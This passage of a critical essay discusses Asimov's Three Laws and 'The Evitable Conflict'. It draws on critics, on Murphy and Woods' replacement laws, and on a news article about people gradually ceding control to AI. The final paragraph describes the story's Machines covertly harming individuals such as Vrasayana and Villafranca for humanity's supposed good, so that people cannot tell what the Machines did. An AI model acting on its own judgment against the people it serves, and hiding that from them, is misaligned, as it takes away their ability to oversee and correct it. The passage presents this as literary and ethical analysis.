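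He concludes that no set of rules can reliably constrain robots. The stories cannot prove this, because Asimov needed plots and so wrote about the robots that went wrong. If U.S. Robots had built 100,000 robots and thirty had caused trouble, the failure rate would be 0.03 per cent, but a collection of stories about those thirty would still make the Laws look hopeless. The stories do show that short rules in ordinary words leave most of the hard decisions to whoever interprets them. Gunn made the same point as a literary critic. According to *Three Laws of Robotics*, he described the robot stories as "twenty-nine variations upon a theme", the theme being the ambiguity of the Laws.

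De Cooman and Petit (2023) note in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that many emerging laws on AI mention the Three Laws, although Asimov's stories describe the Three Laws failing. *Artificial Instinct* (2021), an article on Lem's robots, says that serious scholars of AI ethics sometimes quote the Three Laws as if they were genuine proposals.

In *Beyond Asimov*, the American robotics researchers Murphy and Woods (2009) propose a replacement for Asimov's laws. They argue that nobody can guarantee timely and correct action in every situation. Their first law therefore forbids people to put a robot to work unless the robot and the people around it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety. Under that rule, Silver and his company would have had to answer for the Machines before switching them on. Asimov's First Law puts the duty on the Machines instead, and Byerley has to ask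 them whether they have kept it.

### Giving up control a little at a time

A 2026 Deseret News article uses "The Evitable Conflict" to discuss how people gradually give up control and responsibility to AI for the sake of convenience. People trust smart toasters, AI therapists and the programs that analyse security footage, perhaps because they still feel in control of them. Asimov's managers feel much the same, since they can ignore the Machine's advice, though hardly any of them do.

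The article gives examples but no measurements, so it can't show how much control people have lost. Its comparison is also limited, because the Machines work to a common plan, while the systems that set rents and screen job applicants belong to different firms with different aims. People in Asimov's 2052 have no alternative to the Machines, but a tenant who is unhappy with a rent set by a computer can look for another landlord, at least where landlords don't all use the same program.

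Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist quoted in Deseret News, thinks that applying a principle takes "tremendous social knowledge". He asks how a robot under the First Law would judge someone holding a knife over a fallen soldier, since the person might be an enemy or a medic. The people the Machines govern face the same problem in judging the Machines. Vrasayana, who lost his plant, and Villafranca, who lost his canal, cannot tell whether the Machines attacked them or acted for the good of mankind.
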